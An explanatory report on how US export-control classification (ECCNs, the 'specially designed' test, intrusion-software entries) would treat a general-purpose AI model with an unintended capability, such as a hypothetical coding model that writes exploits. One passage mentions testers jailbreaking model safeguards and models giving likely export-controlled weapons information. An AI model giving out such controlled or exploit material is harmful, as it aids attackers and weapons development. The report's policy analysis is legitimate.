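# Unintended capabilities of AI systems and export classification by designed or disclosed function

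## What is export classification, and when does an AI model raise a problem for it?

Export classification means deciding which entry on an official control list, if any, describes an item. This decision largely determines whether exporting the item requires a government licence. Control lists cover weapons and commercial goods with military uses, such as lasers, navigation equipment and encryption software. Many entries depend on what the maker designed an item to do, and most classifications rely on what the maker knows about it. This seldom causes difficulty for a valve or a radar set. A general-purpose AI model is harder to classify because people can discover, well after its release, that it has an ability its developer neither intended nor knew about.

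In the United States, three departments share responsibility for export controls, as Cremean explains in *AI Export Controls* (2025). The Treasury runs economic sanctions, the State Department licenses weapons exports, and the Commerce Department handles commercial items that could also have military uses. Within Commerce, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles these items and administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS would ordinarily be responsible for an AI model sold to businesses.

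### Who classifies an item, and how

Under BIS's *Part 734*, these regulations cover all items in the United States and all US-origin items wherever they are, with some exclusions. Most of those items need no licence. To find out whether a particular item does, the exporter looks for its Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), the code of an entry on the Commerce Control List.

An ECCN has five characters. The first is a digit from 0 to 9 for the broad category (4 is computers, 5 is telecommunications and information security). The second is a letter from A to E for the type of product, where D means software and E means technology. The last three digits identify the entry. So 5D002, the entry for encryption software, is category 5, type D, entry 002.

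Some entries define items by their physical properties. ECCN 2A226, for example, covers valves with a nominal size of 5 mm or more and a bellows seal, made wholly of or lined with aluminium, nickel or certain of their alloys. Anyone who has the valve can check whether it meets these criteria. Other entries cover only items "specially designed" for some purpose. That legal test depends on the features an item acquired during its development, so examining the item may not be enough to classify it.

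If no entry describes the item, it gets the label EAR99, which BIS calls a "basket" category. The International Trade Administration, another Commerce Department agency, describes EAR99 items as generally low-technology consumer goods. Exporters can usually ship them without a licence but still have to check the destination, the buyer and the intended use. Because EAR99 covers whatever the entries leave out, an item can get this label without anyone having found it harmless.

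The exporter usually classifies an item before shipping it. *Classify your item*, BIS's guidance for companies, offers three routes: ask the manufacturer or developer for the ECCN, work it out from the list, or ask BIS for an official classification. BIS adds that the second route requires a technical understanding of the item. As BIS describes them, none of the three routes requires independent testing. The company supplies the facts, and for a new AI model the company that knows most is the developer. BIS also advises exporters to review their classifications from time to time because the entries on the list may change, not because an exporter may learn something new about an existing product.

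The licence requirements described so far depend on what the item is and where it is going. End-use controls instead depend on who will use an item, or for what, and they can apply to an item that no entry describes. A rule that BIS released in November 2026 is an example, although the chips it covers are also on the list. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a licence requirement for advanced chips when the exporter has "knowledge" that they are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that rents out computing power above a set threshold to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or certain other places. Chips already in a foreign data centre can come under the requirement later if the operator takes on such a customer, even though the chips and their ECCN have not changed.

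BIS can also send an individual company an "is-informed" letter, telling it that a specified export now needs a licence.

### Items, exports and published material

The regulations sort items into commodities, software and technology. BIS's *Part 772* defines software as one or more programs fixed in a tangible medium. It defines technology more narrowly than everyday speech does, as information, such as a blueprint, formula or manual, that is necessary to develop, produce, use or maintain an item. Information that is not necessary for any of these purposes falls outside the definition, even if it is valuable. A commodity is any article, material or supply that is neither software nor technology.

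The sorting has practical effects even within the United States, because an "export" need not cross a border. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an engineer from Brazil, working in San Francisco on a temporary visa, reads controlled source code, that counts as an export to Brazil. BIS's *Deemed Exports* explains that permanent residents of the United States and certain protected persons do not count as foreign for this purpose. Object code, the machine-readable form in which most software is sold, is exempt from this rule. Whether the rule applies to a model can therefore depend on whether the model is technology, source code or something else. The definitions give little direct help with that question, since BIS wrote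 most of them for other things.

Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software is no longer subject to the regulations once someone has made it available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting it on an open website is enough. The exclusion has two exceptions, one for some encryption software and one for files that a machine can use directly to make a firearm, and neither mentions AI. Outside those exceptions, the exclusion applies regardless of what the material can do, so the regulations don't cover a dangerous program that anyone may download.

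### What the law has to classify

The AI models discussed here are programs that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer or a piece of code. The NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, defines a model's weights as the numbers that determine its output. These numbers are set by training, which adjusts them repeatedly using a very large body of text, rather than written by hand by the developer. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

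Some developers publish a model's weights, making it an "open-weight" model. Others keep the weights and sell access through an application programming interface (API). The customer's software sends a request to the developer's computers and receives the answer. The weights stay with the developer, so a customer abroad gets "access to capability rather than possession of technology" (Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*).

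In a 2009 advisory opinion, BIS reasoned that a service providing only computing capacity falls outside the export regulations, because the company ships and transmits nothing to the user. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, lists two further opinions, from 2011 and 2014, and notes that industry has relied widely on all three. In June 2026 the Commerce Department took the opposite view in a directive on two models from the AI company Anthropic, then lifted the restrictions at the end of that month, as Miller reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Whether such a service counts as an export is still an open legal question.

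Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a much smaller and more specific set of examples, that changes how a finished model behaves. It can add a skill or make an existing one easier to bring out. A customer who has the model's weights can fine-tune it without asking anyone, but if the model is closed, the developer decides whether customers may fine-tune it.

Developers limit what users can get from a model by training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts for misuse. A jailbreak is a way around these safeguards, often just a cleverly worded request. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* cites research in which professional testers got past such safeguards more than 70 percent of the time, though that figure will vary considerably with the model and the testers. For classification, it matters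 that a refusal does not show that the model lacks the ability. The ability may still be in the weights, and someone who has the weights can remove the refusals.

A model's answers may also be controlled technology, however the model is classified, for example if they explain how to build a controlled radar component. Just Security's article reports a test of this by the Law Reform Institute, which worked with a specialist in the State Department's weapons rules. The testers asked models from four leading US developers plain questions, without jailbreaks, and every model produced information in at least one weapons category that would probably count as controlled. Nobody built anything from the answers, so the test does not show that they were correct. The article argues that a developer that also runs the service is probably the exporter of such answers, even if it did not intend the model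 to be able to produce them. If that is right, a developer could classify its model correctly and still break the law through the model's output.

### Model M and four ways to miss a capability

In a hypothetical case, a US company trains a model, Model M, and sells it as a coding assistant, keeping the weights closed. Model M has 5 × 10^11 active parameters (the weights it uses on each piece of text) and was trained on 2 × 10^13 tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The company classifies Model M as a tool for writing and repairing code, which it is. Researchers later find that it can also write a working exploit, which is code that uses a flaw in software to break into it or take it over. Model M succeeds in 5% of single attempts.

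One could call this ability unintended, unforeseen, undisclosed or undetected. Each word describes a different fact about the developer, although people often use them interchangeably. A legal test that works in one of these cases may be useless in another.

An unintended capability is one the developer did not set out to produce. This concerns aims only. The makers of Model M may have fully expected that a model good at repairing code would be fairly good at attacking it, and still not have built it for that. If they did not expect it, the capability was also unforeseen. (A developer can hardly aim at something it does not expect to be possible, so unforeseen capabilities are in practice unintended too. Plenty of unintended ones are foreseen.)

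A known but undisclosed capability is one the developer has seen and kept to itself. The developer may have designed the product for it or discovered it unexpectedly late in testing. A model may also have a capability that no test revealed, because the testers used the wrong prompts, gave the model no tools or stopped too soon. If Model M succeeds in 5% of its attempts to write an exploit, a tester who asks for only one will see it fail 19 times out of 20.

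Suppose an entry on the control list covers software for writing exploits and applies by designed function, meaning what the developer built the item to do. The entry would then not cover any unintended capability. Whether the company expected the capability does not obviously change this, because expecting a result is different from building for it, though a regulator could argue that a company that expected the exploits and sold the model anyway had in effect designed it to write them. Publishing the test results would not bring Model M under the entry either.

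If classification depends instead on disclosed function, meaning what the developer tells the authority or the public, then the developer's knowledge matters rather than its aims. A developer that finds the ability by accident and reports it has given BIS the information it needs. The test fails if the developer conceals the ability. It also fails, through no one's fault, if testing never revealed the ability, since an honest company cannot report what it has not seen.

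| The capability was | Test of designed function | Test of disclosed function |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended | Misses it | Catches it if the developer knows of it and reports it |
| Unforeseen | Misses it, because it was also unintended | Misses it until someone finds and reports it |
| Known but undisclosed | Catches it if the developer built the item for it and the records show this | Misses it |
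| Present but never brought out in testing | Catches it only if the developer was aiming at it | Misses it |

Model M's ability to write exploits was unintended, and no test had revealed it when the company classified the model. Classification by designed function and classification by disclosed function therefore both miss it, even though nobody lied or misread the control list.

When the researchers publish their discovery, people's knowledge of Model M changes, but its weights remain the same as on the day of the first sale. In a note on software keys in Part 734, BIS warns that changing or adding features may affect an item's classification, but nobody has added a feature to Model M. The discovery makes no difference under a test of designed function, because the company still built a coding assistant. Under a test of disclosed function, the company now has something to report, and the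 classification could change even though the model has not.

Foreign customers could have used the ability since they signed up. The company can still cut off their access because the weights are closed. If it had posted the weights on an open website, it could not retrieve them, and the exclusion for published material would probably have put them outside the regulations.

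## Why do control lists describe what an item was designed to do?

An entry that covered any software able to write exploits would have applied to Model M from its first sale, whether or not anyone knew of the ability. Control lists seldom use such broad wording, although some entries for missile technology do depend on what an item is "capable of". Regulators write narrower entries for several reasons. Exporters have to classify goods before they ship them, and can go to prison for a deliberate violation. Most controlled technology also has civilian uses, and dozens of governments have to agree on the wording. Some of these reasons, however, are better arguments for listing properties that anyone can measure than for a test of design.

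### From product names to purposes

Control lists describe products by their attributes because the simplest approach, naming each make and model, would not work. Writing for a federal appeals court in *United States of America v. Doli Syarief Pulungan*, Easterbrook (2009) explained that a regulation that tried to list every bicycle would miss some, and that manufacturers would rename others. Some of the attributes that lists describe are physical, like the size of the valves in ECCN 2A226.

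Regulators described items by their purpose when physical descriptions were inadequate. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their embargo on the Communist bloc through a committee called COCOM. *United States of America v. Walter L. Lachman* (Dyk, 2004), another appeals court judgment, quotes the minutes of a 1975 COCOM meeting at which the US delegation said that the committee had resorted to the phrase "specially designed" when it was difficult to define exactly the equipment it wanted to embargo. The phrase became one of the basic terms of export control, and the judgment notes that it appeared more than 100 times in the US control list of 1988.

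The US Munitions List, which covers weapons, relied even more heavily on an item's purpose. The Arms Export Control Act of 1976 gives little guidance on what counts as a "defense article", as Pasco (2014) explains, so the State Department supplied its own policy. Under that policy, which reforms replaced in 2013, an item was supposed to be controlled only if its maker had specifically intended it for a military application.

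### What governments can agree on

COCOM disbanded in 1994. The main international lists of conventional arms and dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses) now come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states. The group works by consensus and its decisions are politically binding, according to the WTO. Its members agree on common lists, and each applies them through national controls.

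The group's published criteria for choosing dual-use items, in a compilation from the Wassenaar Arrangement (2018), start from military importance. An item should be a major or key element in developing, producing, using or enhancing military capabilities. Members then evaluate it against four further points:

- whether countries outside the group can already supply it;
- whether governments can control its export effectively;
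- whether they can write a clear and objective specification of it;
- whether another international regime already controls it.

Foreign availability matters because a control achieves little if the buyer can get the same thing elsewhere. US law similarly requires the government, when it considers controls on an emerging technology, to weigh the technology's development abroad, the effect of a control on development at home, and how well the control would limit the technology's spread, as Cremean explains.

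The designer's purpose is not among the four points, and the demand for a clear and objective specification seems to count against using it. Two officials in different countries who measure the same valve should get the same answer, but they may well disagree about what the manufacturer intended. The need for international agreement is therefore a good reason for precise wording but a poor reason for wording that depends on design. It does help explain why members would resist a very broad entry, since each has exporters to protect and any one of them can block it under a consensus rule.

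### Keeping ordinary trade off the list

The best argument for design-based wording is that it keeps ordinary trade free of licensing. A list of everything that could contribute to a weapon would cover much of the electronics industry, and most licence applications would be for harmless products such as phones and audio players. An entry limited to items designed for a military or other sensitive purpose covers far fewer products. Exporters can also tell before the first shipment whether such an entry covers their product, because the design is settled by then and the customer's eventual use is not.

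How much such an entry leaves out depends on what "specially designed" means, which was the question in *Lachman*. The case concerned a hot isostatic press, which squeezes material equally from all directions and can make carbon composites dense enough for rocket parts. In 1988 the US list covered presses with a chamber at least 5 inches across, along with "specially designed" controls for them. A US company, Fiber Materials, had agreed to supply India with an 18-inch press, then amended the contract to a 4.9-inch one. It shipped the small press with a control panel that could also run a large one. Three years later its engineers connected the panel to a larger press from Switzerland.

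The defendants argued that "specially designed" meant designed exclusively for the controlled use. Judge Dyk rejected this because an exporter could then avoid controls on any sensitive item by giving it a second, harmless use. The court held that a device is specially designed for a controlled item if someone intentionally created it for use with that item and it can in fact be used that way. Both conditions are necessary. A device that could work with a controlled item only in theory is not covered, so legitimate trade can continue.

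The evidence of intention included a letter that the company's president signed on the day of the contract amendment, promising that the equipment would have added capacity for a larger vessel. The government also presented evidence that he had told the engineers to base the panel on one for 20-inch presses. In addition, the panel had controllers for five heating zones, while the small press had only two. The defendants disputed parts of this account, but it shows that a test of design requires proof of intention.

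### The present definition, step by step

The present definition came in with a rule in the Federal Register (2013) that April. It starts with a broad "catch" and then releases some of what it has caught. Under the text that BIS publishes, an item is caught if it meets either of two conditions:

- its development gave it properties that are "peculiarly responsible" for its meeting or surpassing what the entry specifies, whether that is a performance level, a characteristic or a function;
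- it is a part, component, accessory, attachment or piece of software for use in or with an item on a control list.

BIS explains "peculiarly responsible" with the example of a garage-door opener. ECCN 1A007 covers equipment specially designed to set off explosive charges electrically. A garage-door opener sends a coded signal that makes another device act, so someone could use it to trigger a charge. But it is not specially designed for that purpose, because its range is short and its coding is simpler than such equipment usually needs. A transmitter with a longer range, coding that resists interference and signals specific to blasting caps would be controlled. BIS says the link must be a direct and proximate causal relationship that is "central or special" to the controlled function.

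The condition about parts is far broader and, on its own, would cover every screw in a fighter aircraft. Six releases narrow it, and an item that meets any one of them is excluded. In the table, "lightly controlled" means that BIS controls a product only for anti-terrorism reasons.

| Release | What it covers | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| (b)(1) | An item that certain earlier government rulings placed in EAR99 or in an entry without a "specially designed" test | The ruling |
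| (b)(2) | Screws, washers, springs, wire, solder and similar small parts | The item itself |
| (b)(3) | An item that matches, in function, performance, form and fit, one used in an unlisted or lightly controlled product that has reached production | A comparison of the two items |
| (b)(4) | An item developed for use in listed products and also in unlisted or lightly controlled ones | Documents from its development |
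| (b)(5) | A general-purpose item, developed with no particular product or type of product in mind | Documents from its development |
| (b)(6) | An item developed for unlisted products, or for a mix of unlisted and lightly controlled ones | Documents from its development |

These releases are available only for parts, components, accessories, attachments and software. BIS's *Specially Designed FAQs* explains that whether a complete product or a material is specially designed depends only on whether it meets the "peculiarly responsible" condition. If it does not, that control does not apply to it.

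For the last three releases, the exporter needs documents written during development, such as concept designs, marketing plans, patent declarations or contracts. Suppose two firms develop identical brackets for a military aircraft, and both expect to sell them for a new civilian truck as well. One firm has a marketing plan from that period that mentions the truck, while the other discussed the truck only in conversation. If neither bracket qualifies for any other release, the first firm's bracket is free of the "specially designed" control and the second firm's is not, even if the second firm writes a plan later.

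On a literal reading, the catch does not require intention, because it refers to properties that an item has "as a result of development", and development can have results that nobody wanted. This may bring the definition closer to a test of capability than its name suggests. BIS's notes support both a test of intention and a test of capability, since they define a commodity's function as the action it is designed to perform, but a piece of software's function as the action it performs. Industry complained about the ambiguity before the rule was final. Hart, an export compliance director who commented on the draft, objected that BIS presented its definition as compatible with both *Lachman* and the international missile technology regime's definition. The missile definition requires that equipment be incapable of serving other purposes, which is close to the reading the *Lachman* court had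 rejected.

Suppose an entry covered software "specially designed" to write exploits. BIS could argue that Model M is covered because training is part of development and gave the model this ability, which would make the company's aims irrelevant. The company could answer that whatever lets the model write exploits also lets it repair code, so none of it is peculiarly responsible for the exploits. That answer has a weakness, because BIS's notes accept that different products may share such properties. But because Model M is software, the company could also claim the general-purpose release. Its concept papers and marketing plans would accurately describe an assistant for anyone's code, with no particular product in mind, and would not mention exploits. The developer's purposes can therefore matter under the releases even if they are irrelevant under the catch.

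### Which know-how counts as "required"

Making a controlled product takes a great deal of ordinary knowledge, and a control on all of it would cover basic engineering. The regulations therefore limit many technology entries to what is "required" for the product, meaning only the portion that is peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions. The same definition applies to software.

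BIS illustrates the term "required" with a product that is controlled if it operates at or above 400 MHz. With production technologies A, B and C, a manufacturer can reach only 399 MHz. Adding D and E brings the product to 400 MHz or more. The manufacturer needs all five technologies to build the controlled product, but only D and E are "required" because they take it over the threshold.

This works well when an engineer can add or remove a step and see how the product's performance changes. It works less well when the entry sets no performance level. ECCN 9A610.a, for example, covers certain military aircraft, and the controlled characteristic is that the aircraft is specially designed "for military use". Any technology peculiar to making such an aircraft is then "required", however minor, so the aircraft's purpose also determines the status of the technology used to make it.

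### How the maker's own account enters

Even when an exporter asks BIS for an official classification instead of self-classifying, BIS relies on what the company knows. BIS's procedure requires the applicant to supply literature, specifications or papers with enough technical detail for BIS to classify the item. The applicant must also recommend a classification and justify it by reference to the parameters in the entry. An applicant that cannot decide on a classification must explain why.

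Under BIS's *Processing of Classification Requests and Advisory Opinions*, a request may normally cover up to six items, and BIS is to answer within 14 calendar days of receiving it. That is enough time to compare a data sheet with an entry, but hardly enough to investigate a complicated product from scratch. In older guidance, BIS warns that sales literature, which companies often write for other reasons, cannot replace data on every relevant parameter. BIS can therefore see when an application lacks a figure that the entry requires, but it has no similar way to notice a property that the applicant has not discovered and the entry does not mention.

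If a part would qualify for release (b)(3) except for small changes in form or fit, the applicant can ask the government to treat those changes as insignificant. The Commerce, State and Defense departments review the request and must all agree. Even in this review, the applicant explains the changes and why they are minor.

A request for Model M before its first sale would have described a coding assistant, so BIS could have followed every step correctly and still based its answer on an incomplete description.

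### Fair notice and the threat of prison

Exporters have a strong claim to clear rules because breaking them can carry criminal penalties. Lynch (2013) noted in *United States of America v. Zhen Zhou Wu* that a person who wilfully broke either the arms export rules or the dual-use rules at the time faced a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. The US Constitution requires a criminal law to give people adequate notice of what it forbids. Two appeals courts have considered how this requirement applies when a control depends on why or how someone made an item.

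In 2007, Doli Pulungan tried to export 100 Leupold riflescopes to Indonesia without a licence. The Munitions List covered riflescopes "manufactured to military specifications". The State Department had told the manufacturer in 2003 that this model was covered, but had not told the public. At trial, an official repeated the department's conclusion but would not say what the specifications were or why the scope met them. The judge then instructed the jury that, as a matter of law, the scope was covered. The jury convicted Pulungan, and he received a 48-month sentence.

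The Seventh Circuit reversed the conviction. Easterbrook wrote that an unpublished classification, made on undisclosed criteria and closed to any challenge, would amount to secret law. The government had to prove, not just assert, that the scope fitted the entry. But the reversal rested on the narrower ground that the government had not shown Pulungan knew the scope required a licence, which it conceded it had to do. He had lied to his associates and believed he was breaking the law, but he was thinking of an arms embargo on Indonesia that had ended two years earlier.

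The *Wu* case is more useful for comparing kinds of control-list entry, because the same defendants exported parts under two kinds. Zhen Zhou Wu and Yufeng Wei ran a company that bought electronic components in the United States for customers in China. In 2006 the company shipped phase shifters, small chips that adjust the timing of one wave relative to another. The Munitions List covered components "specifically designed or modified" for use with certain military electronics, unless they were in normal commercial use.

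Officials disagreed about how to classify these chips. The Commerce Department classified them as dual-use items in 2002. A Defense Department committee privately told the manufacturer in 2003 that they belonged under the arms rules. The State Department ruled on one of the two models in December 2007, 18 months after the exports. For the other model, it only certified its view to the court before trial.

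The First Circuit nevertheless rejected the argument that the entry was too vague to apply to these defendants. Lynch reasoned that the relevant facts were clear enough, even if they were hard to prove: whether the chips had been designed for military use, whether they worked with the listed equipment, and whether they were in normal commercial use. The defendants were experienced traders, their suppliers had warned them about the chips, and they could have sought an official ruling. The law also punished only wilful violations.

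The convictions on the two phase-shifter counts were still overturned, because the trial judge had told the jury to accept the State Department's after-the-fact conclusions instead of letting it decide whether the entry covered the chips on the day of export. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Wei's appeal (*Yufeng Wei v. United States*, 2013).

The company had also shipped converters, which translate between analogue and digital signals. Phones and audio players contain converters too, but the control list entry, ECCN 3A001, covered those rated to work from −55 °C to 125 °C. The manufacturer's ordering information gave that range for the converters the company shipped. The judge may have made a similar mistake in instructing the jury on these counts, but the appeals court upheld the convictions because nobody disputed that the converters fitted the entry.

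The rulings give only limited support to design-based control. Courts will tolerate it, at least against experienced exporters who had warnings and could have asked for guidance. But the entry based on a measurable property gave better notice. Wu and Wei resold products they had not designed and had no special access to the designers' intentions, whereas anyone could look up a converter's temperature range. Fair notice therefore favors public criteria that an exporter can check before shipping, and a manufacturer's purpose meets that standard only if the exporter can find evidence of it.

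The State Department had by then proposed to replace the general description of military electronic components with a "positive list" of specific items, which appeared to include phase shifters. But Export Law Blog points out that a description precise enough to avoid covering too much may be clear only to a highly skilled engineer in the field. An exporter would then need an expert to tell whether an item is covered.

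*Wu* would also matter to Model M's developer if BIS announced, after the researchers' discovery, that the model had been controlled all along. In a criminal case over earlier sales, a jury could not rely on the announcement alone and would have to find that an entry in force at the time covered the model. Prosecutors would also have to prove that the company acted wilfully, which would be difficult if it had not known of the ability.

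### What a maker is assumed to know

According to *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement* (Evans, 2009), international export control assumes that governments can know whom to direct controls against, can control the transfer of technology, and can define the items to be controlled. When governments define items by what they were designed to do, they also assume that the maker knows what an item does and that this will stay the same unless someone changes the item.

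When goods are made to a specification, the maker usually knows what they can do. The maker of a valve knows its size and lining, and the maker of a press knows the width of its chamber. A converter's temperature rating does not improve after the sale. Much the same is true of materials. The regulations define a superalloy partly by whether it lasts more than 1,000 hours under a set stress at 649 °C, and a laboratory can repeat that test if there is doubt.

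The rules on modified goods rest on the same idea. BIS treats a commodity as still in production if changes only improve its reliability, lower its cost or make similar refinements. A new version that changes the commodity's basic performance or capability is back in "development" until it enters production. A new capability is thus expected to come with a new version, which gives the maker an obvious occasion to reclassify the product.

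The phase shifter case shows that even a fixed and well-understood item can be hard to classify. Nobody suggested that the chips had hidden abilities. The departments disagreed about which list the chips belonged on, and better technical knowledge might not have resolved the disagreement.

People also find new uses for old goods, but these seldom reveal anything new about the goods. Someone who triggers an explosive with a garage-door opener is using a signal that the manufacturer designed and could describe in full. Regulators can address such misuse through end-use controls without changing the product's classification. Model M's ability to write exploits is different because its developer could not have described it.

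## How would existing control lists classify a general-purpose AI model?

Under the US control list as it stands in December 2026, Model M would most likely be EAR99, the label for items that no entry describes. The researchers' discovery would not change this, because the list's entries for software that produces exploits apply only to software developed or modified for that purpose. The EU's rules on surveillance technology have a similar limit, while a Chinese draft from October 2026 relies partly on a model's size and ranking.

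US exporters follow a fixed order of review, set out in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. They start with the Munitions List, because the State Department licenses anything on it. According to BIS's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022), exploits for military attack may belong there, but Model M is a commercial product that its maker never aimed at military users. Exporters then pick a category of the Commerce Control List (for Model M, category 4, computers) and a product group. They first check the group's entries for military and space items formerly on the Munitions List, then its remaining entries.

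### Software, technology or neither

Even choosing a product group for Model M is awkward. Group D covers software, which consists of programs, and the regulations treat a program as a sequence of instructions for a computer. The code that runs Model M fits that description well, but the weights, which determine most of the model's behavior, are numbers rather than instructions. Since the code and weights are useless without each other, an exporter could reasonably treat them together as software.

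Group E covers technology, which is information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. The weights are arguably necessary for using Model M, but this has no effect unless an entry controls technology for using such a model. BIS once placed model weights in group E, under ECCN 4E091, but removed that entry in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

A foreign customer may also receive no item at all. In the 2022 guidance, BIS said that running security-testing software from a US server for a client abroad is not an export, although the Commerce Department took a different view of two AI models in June 2026. Either way, the company needs a classification if it wants to copy the weights to a data centre abroad.

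Several entries in categories 4 and 5 come close to describing a coding assistant:

| Entry | What it covers | Model M |
|---|---|---|
| 4D001 | Software specially designed or modified to develop or produce certain listed computers and software | Outside, because the company built it for code of every kind |
| 4D993.a | Software that uses mathematical techniques to prove or validate programs, designed or modified for programs of more than 500,000 instructions | Outside, unless the company designed it to check such large programs in this way |
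| 4D993.b | Software that generates source code automatically from data that listed sensors supply online | Outside, because it works from a user's request |
| 4D994 | Software specially designed or modified to develop, produce or use many ordinary computers | Probably outside, because "use" here means operating, installing, maintaining or repairing the computer |
| 5D002.c.3.a | Software designed or modified for codebreaking tasks such as password cracking | Outside, even if it can write a password cracker |

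A mistake about 4D993 or 4D994 would not matter much for most sales, because BIS controls both entries only for anti-terrorism reasons.

### The intrusion-software entries

ECCN 4D004 comes closest to what the researchers found. It covers software for three activities: generating intrusion software, commanding and controlling it, and delivering it. The software must be "specially designed" or modified for at least one of them. Generation is the relevant activity for Model M because the model writes exploits.

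BIS defines intrusion software in two parts. The software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus products and firewalls, or to defeat protective countermeasures, such as sandboxing, which keeps a program from affecting the rest of the computer. It must also extract or alter data, or change a program's normal execution path so that the program runs outside instructions. The definition excludes debuggers and reverse-engineering tools. An exploit from Model M that escapes a sandbox and runs an attacker's instructions would meet both parts.

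Model M, however, must itself be "specially designed" or modified for generating such exploits. Even if BIS argued that training gave it the relevant properties, the company could claim the release for general-purpose software, since its development documents describe an assistant for all kinds of code. BIS could not rely much on the words "or modified" either, since the company never modified Model M for writing exploits. If the company fine-tuned a version for that task, 4D004 could cover that version while the original model remained EAR99.

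The history of the entry also favors the company. Security companies objected when the United States proposed applying the Wassenaar Arrangement's original wording. According to the later US rule on GovInfo, the United States negotiated changes with the other members in 2016 and 2017. The members added "command and control" to focus the entry more closely on tools that people can use maliciously, and they excluded some products that only deliver software updates. If BIS read the entry to cover an ordinary coding assistant, it would revive the problem those negotiations were meant to solve.

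The related technology entry, 4E001.c, covers "technology" for the "development" of intrusion software. A note added in the same negotiations excludes "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response". Vulnerability disclosure means identifying or reporting a flaw to the people responsible for getting it fixed, or analysing it with them, in order to fix it. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about an incident with the people responsible for dealing with it. Both exclusions depend on who receives the information and why, and BIS says they do not cover routine sharing with someone who has no such responsibility.

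The controls apply to tools for producing, directing or delivering exploits and to the know-how for writing them, but not to the exploits themselves. BIS explains that the Wassenaar decisions left exploits out of 4D004, so an unpublished exploit that is ready to run is normally EAR99.

### A narrow model with the same ability

Suppose a second company trains a model of the same size on thousands of exploits and sells it to penetration testers, who break into computer systems with the owner's permission. This narrow model also succeeds in 5% of single attempts. Its training plan, marketing and contracts all describe a tool for writing exploits. If the exploits meet the definition of intrusion software, the narrow model is a clear case for 4D004. According to BIS, however, a testing product with usable encryption functions generally falls under the encryption entries instead, so the ECCN could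 depend on how the company packages the model.

Model M writes the same exploits as the narrow model, with the same success rate, but is EAR99. The narrow model falls under 4D004, which sets no level of performance, so both classifications would stay the same even if the narrow model succeeded only 1% of the time and Model M succeeded half the time.

The difference matters more for some customers than for others. A licence exception for cybersecurity items lets the second company sell without a licence to most private customers in most countries. Banks, insurers and civilian medical institutions qualify even in many countries where other private buyers do not. But the company would generally need a licence to sell to a government agency in a country such as China. It also cannot use the exception if it has reason to know that the buyer will use the product on a system without the owner's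 permission. The list would not require the company that sells Model M to get a licence before sending the model's weights to the same Chinese agency, though an end-use control might.

A design test makes some sense here because the narrow model's sales team looks for customers who want exploits. Those customers are more likely to include attackers than Model M's customers, who mostly want working code. But an attacker who learns what Model M can do has no reason to prefer the narrow model, and may choose Model M because it is easier to obtain.

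### The expired control on geospatial software

In January 2020, BIS began controlling one specialised kind of AI software under ECCN 0D521, part of a temporary series for items that no other entry covers. The Commerce Department can add an item to the series, with the agreement of the Defense and State departments, if the item offers a significant military or intelligence advantage or if foreign policy calls for control.

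The entry covered software "specially designed" for training a deep convolutional neural network, a type of AI often used on images, to analyse geospatial imagery automatically. As eCFR sets out, the software also had to do all of the following:

- give the user a graphical interface for marking objects, such as vehicles or houses, as positive and negative examples;
- adjust the positive examples for scale, colour and rotation;
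- train the network on both sets of examples;
- use the trained network to find objects by matching their rotational patterns.

This control appears to have expired, although the entry is still printed in the regulations. According to the table in the regulations, the software becomes EAR99 on 6 January 2023 unless BIS renews the control or moves the software to another entry. The amendment history lists changes in January 2021 and January 2022 but none after that.

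The entry would not have covered Model M even if it had been in force. It also would not have covered a general-purpose model that could find vehicles in satellite images, because such a model would not need the interface or the rotation step, and its developer would not have designed it to train another network. If Model M had written a program with all the listed features at a user's request, the entry could have covered the program but not the model.

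Cremean describes US controls on AI software as narrow and aimed only at niche, closed-weight AI. For this, Cremean cites commentary on the 2020 control and on BIS's January 2025 AI rules, which included the entry for model weights. Neither control remains.

BIS could use the temporary series again. An entry in it may identify an item by model number, so BIS could in principle list Model M by name without determining what its maker intended. But BIS would first have to know about the exploits.

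### The argument that the law already covers Model M

The strongest argument for controlling Model M under the present list relies on 4E001.c, the technology entry. Unlike 4D004, it does not require the exported item to be "specially designed". It covers information necessary for developing intrusion software, whatever the exporter's reason for having it. Technology can take any tangible or intangible form, and BIS lists "models", formulae and tables as examples. On this argument, if Model M's weights contain the information someone needs to write an exploit, they are controlled technology even though the company sells a coding assistant.

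The wording of 4E001 offers some further support. Paragraphs a and b control technology "according to the General Technology Note", which limits control to know-how that is "required", meaning peculiarly responsible for the controlled function. Paragraph c doesn't mention the Note, so BIS could argue that it covers know-how even if that know-how is equally useful for repairing code.

To succeed, BIS would first have to show that weights are information in the sense of the definition, but nobody can read a method of attack from them as an engineer reads a blueprint. BIS's examples include "models", but the word comes between diagrams and formulae and probably refers to engineering models. BIS would also have to show that the weights are necessary for developing intrusion software, which would be harder because people wrote exploits long before Model M existed. If "necessary" meant only "useful",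 the entry would also cover a private programming course. The company could add that BIS created a separate entry for model weights in 2025, which suggests that BIS did not think the older entries covered them.

The argument is stronger for a model's individual answers. Just Security argues that the legal definitions depend on the content of information, not on whether an engineer or a model produced it. One objection is that models learn largely from public text, and the regulations do not cover published information. The article replies that a model can combine scattered facts into guidance that nobody has published, and that an answer to one user is not itself a publication.

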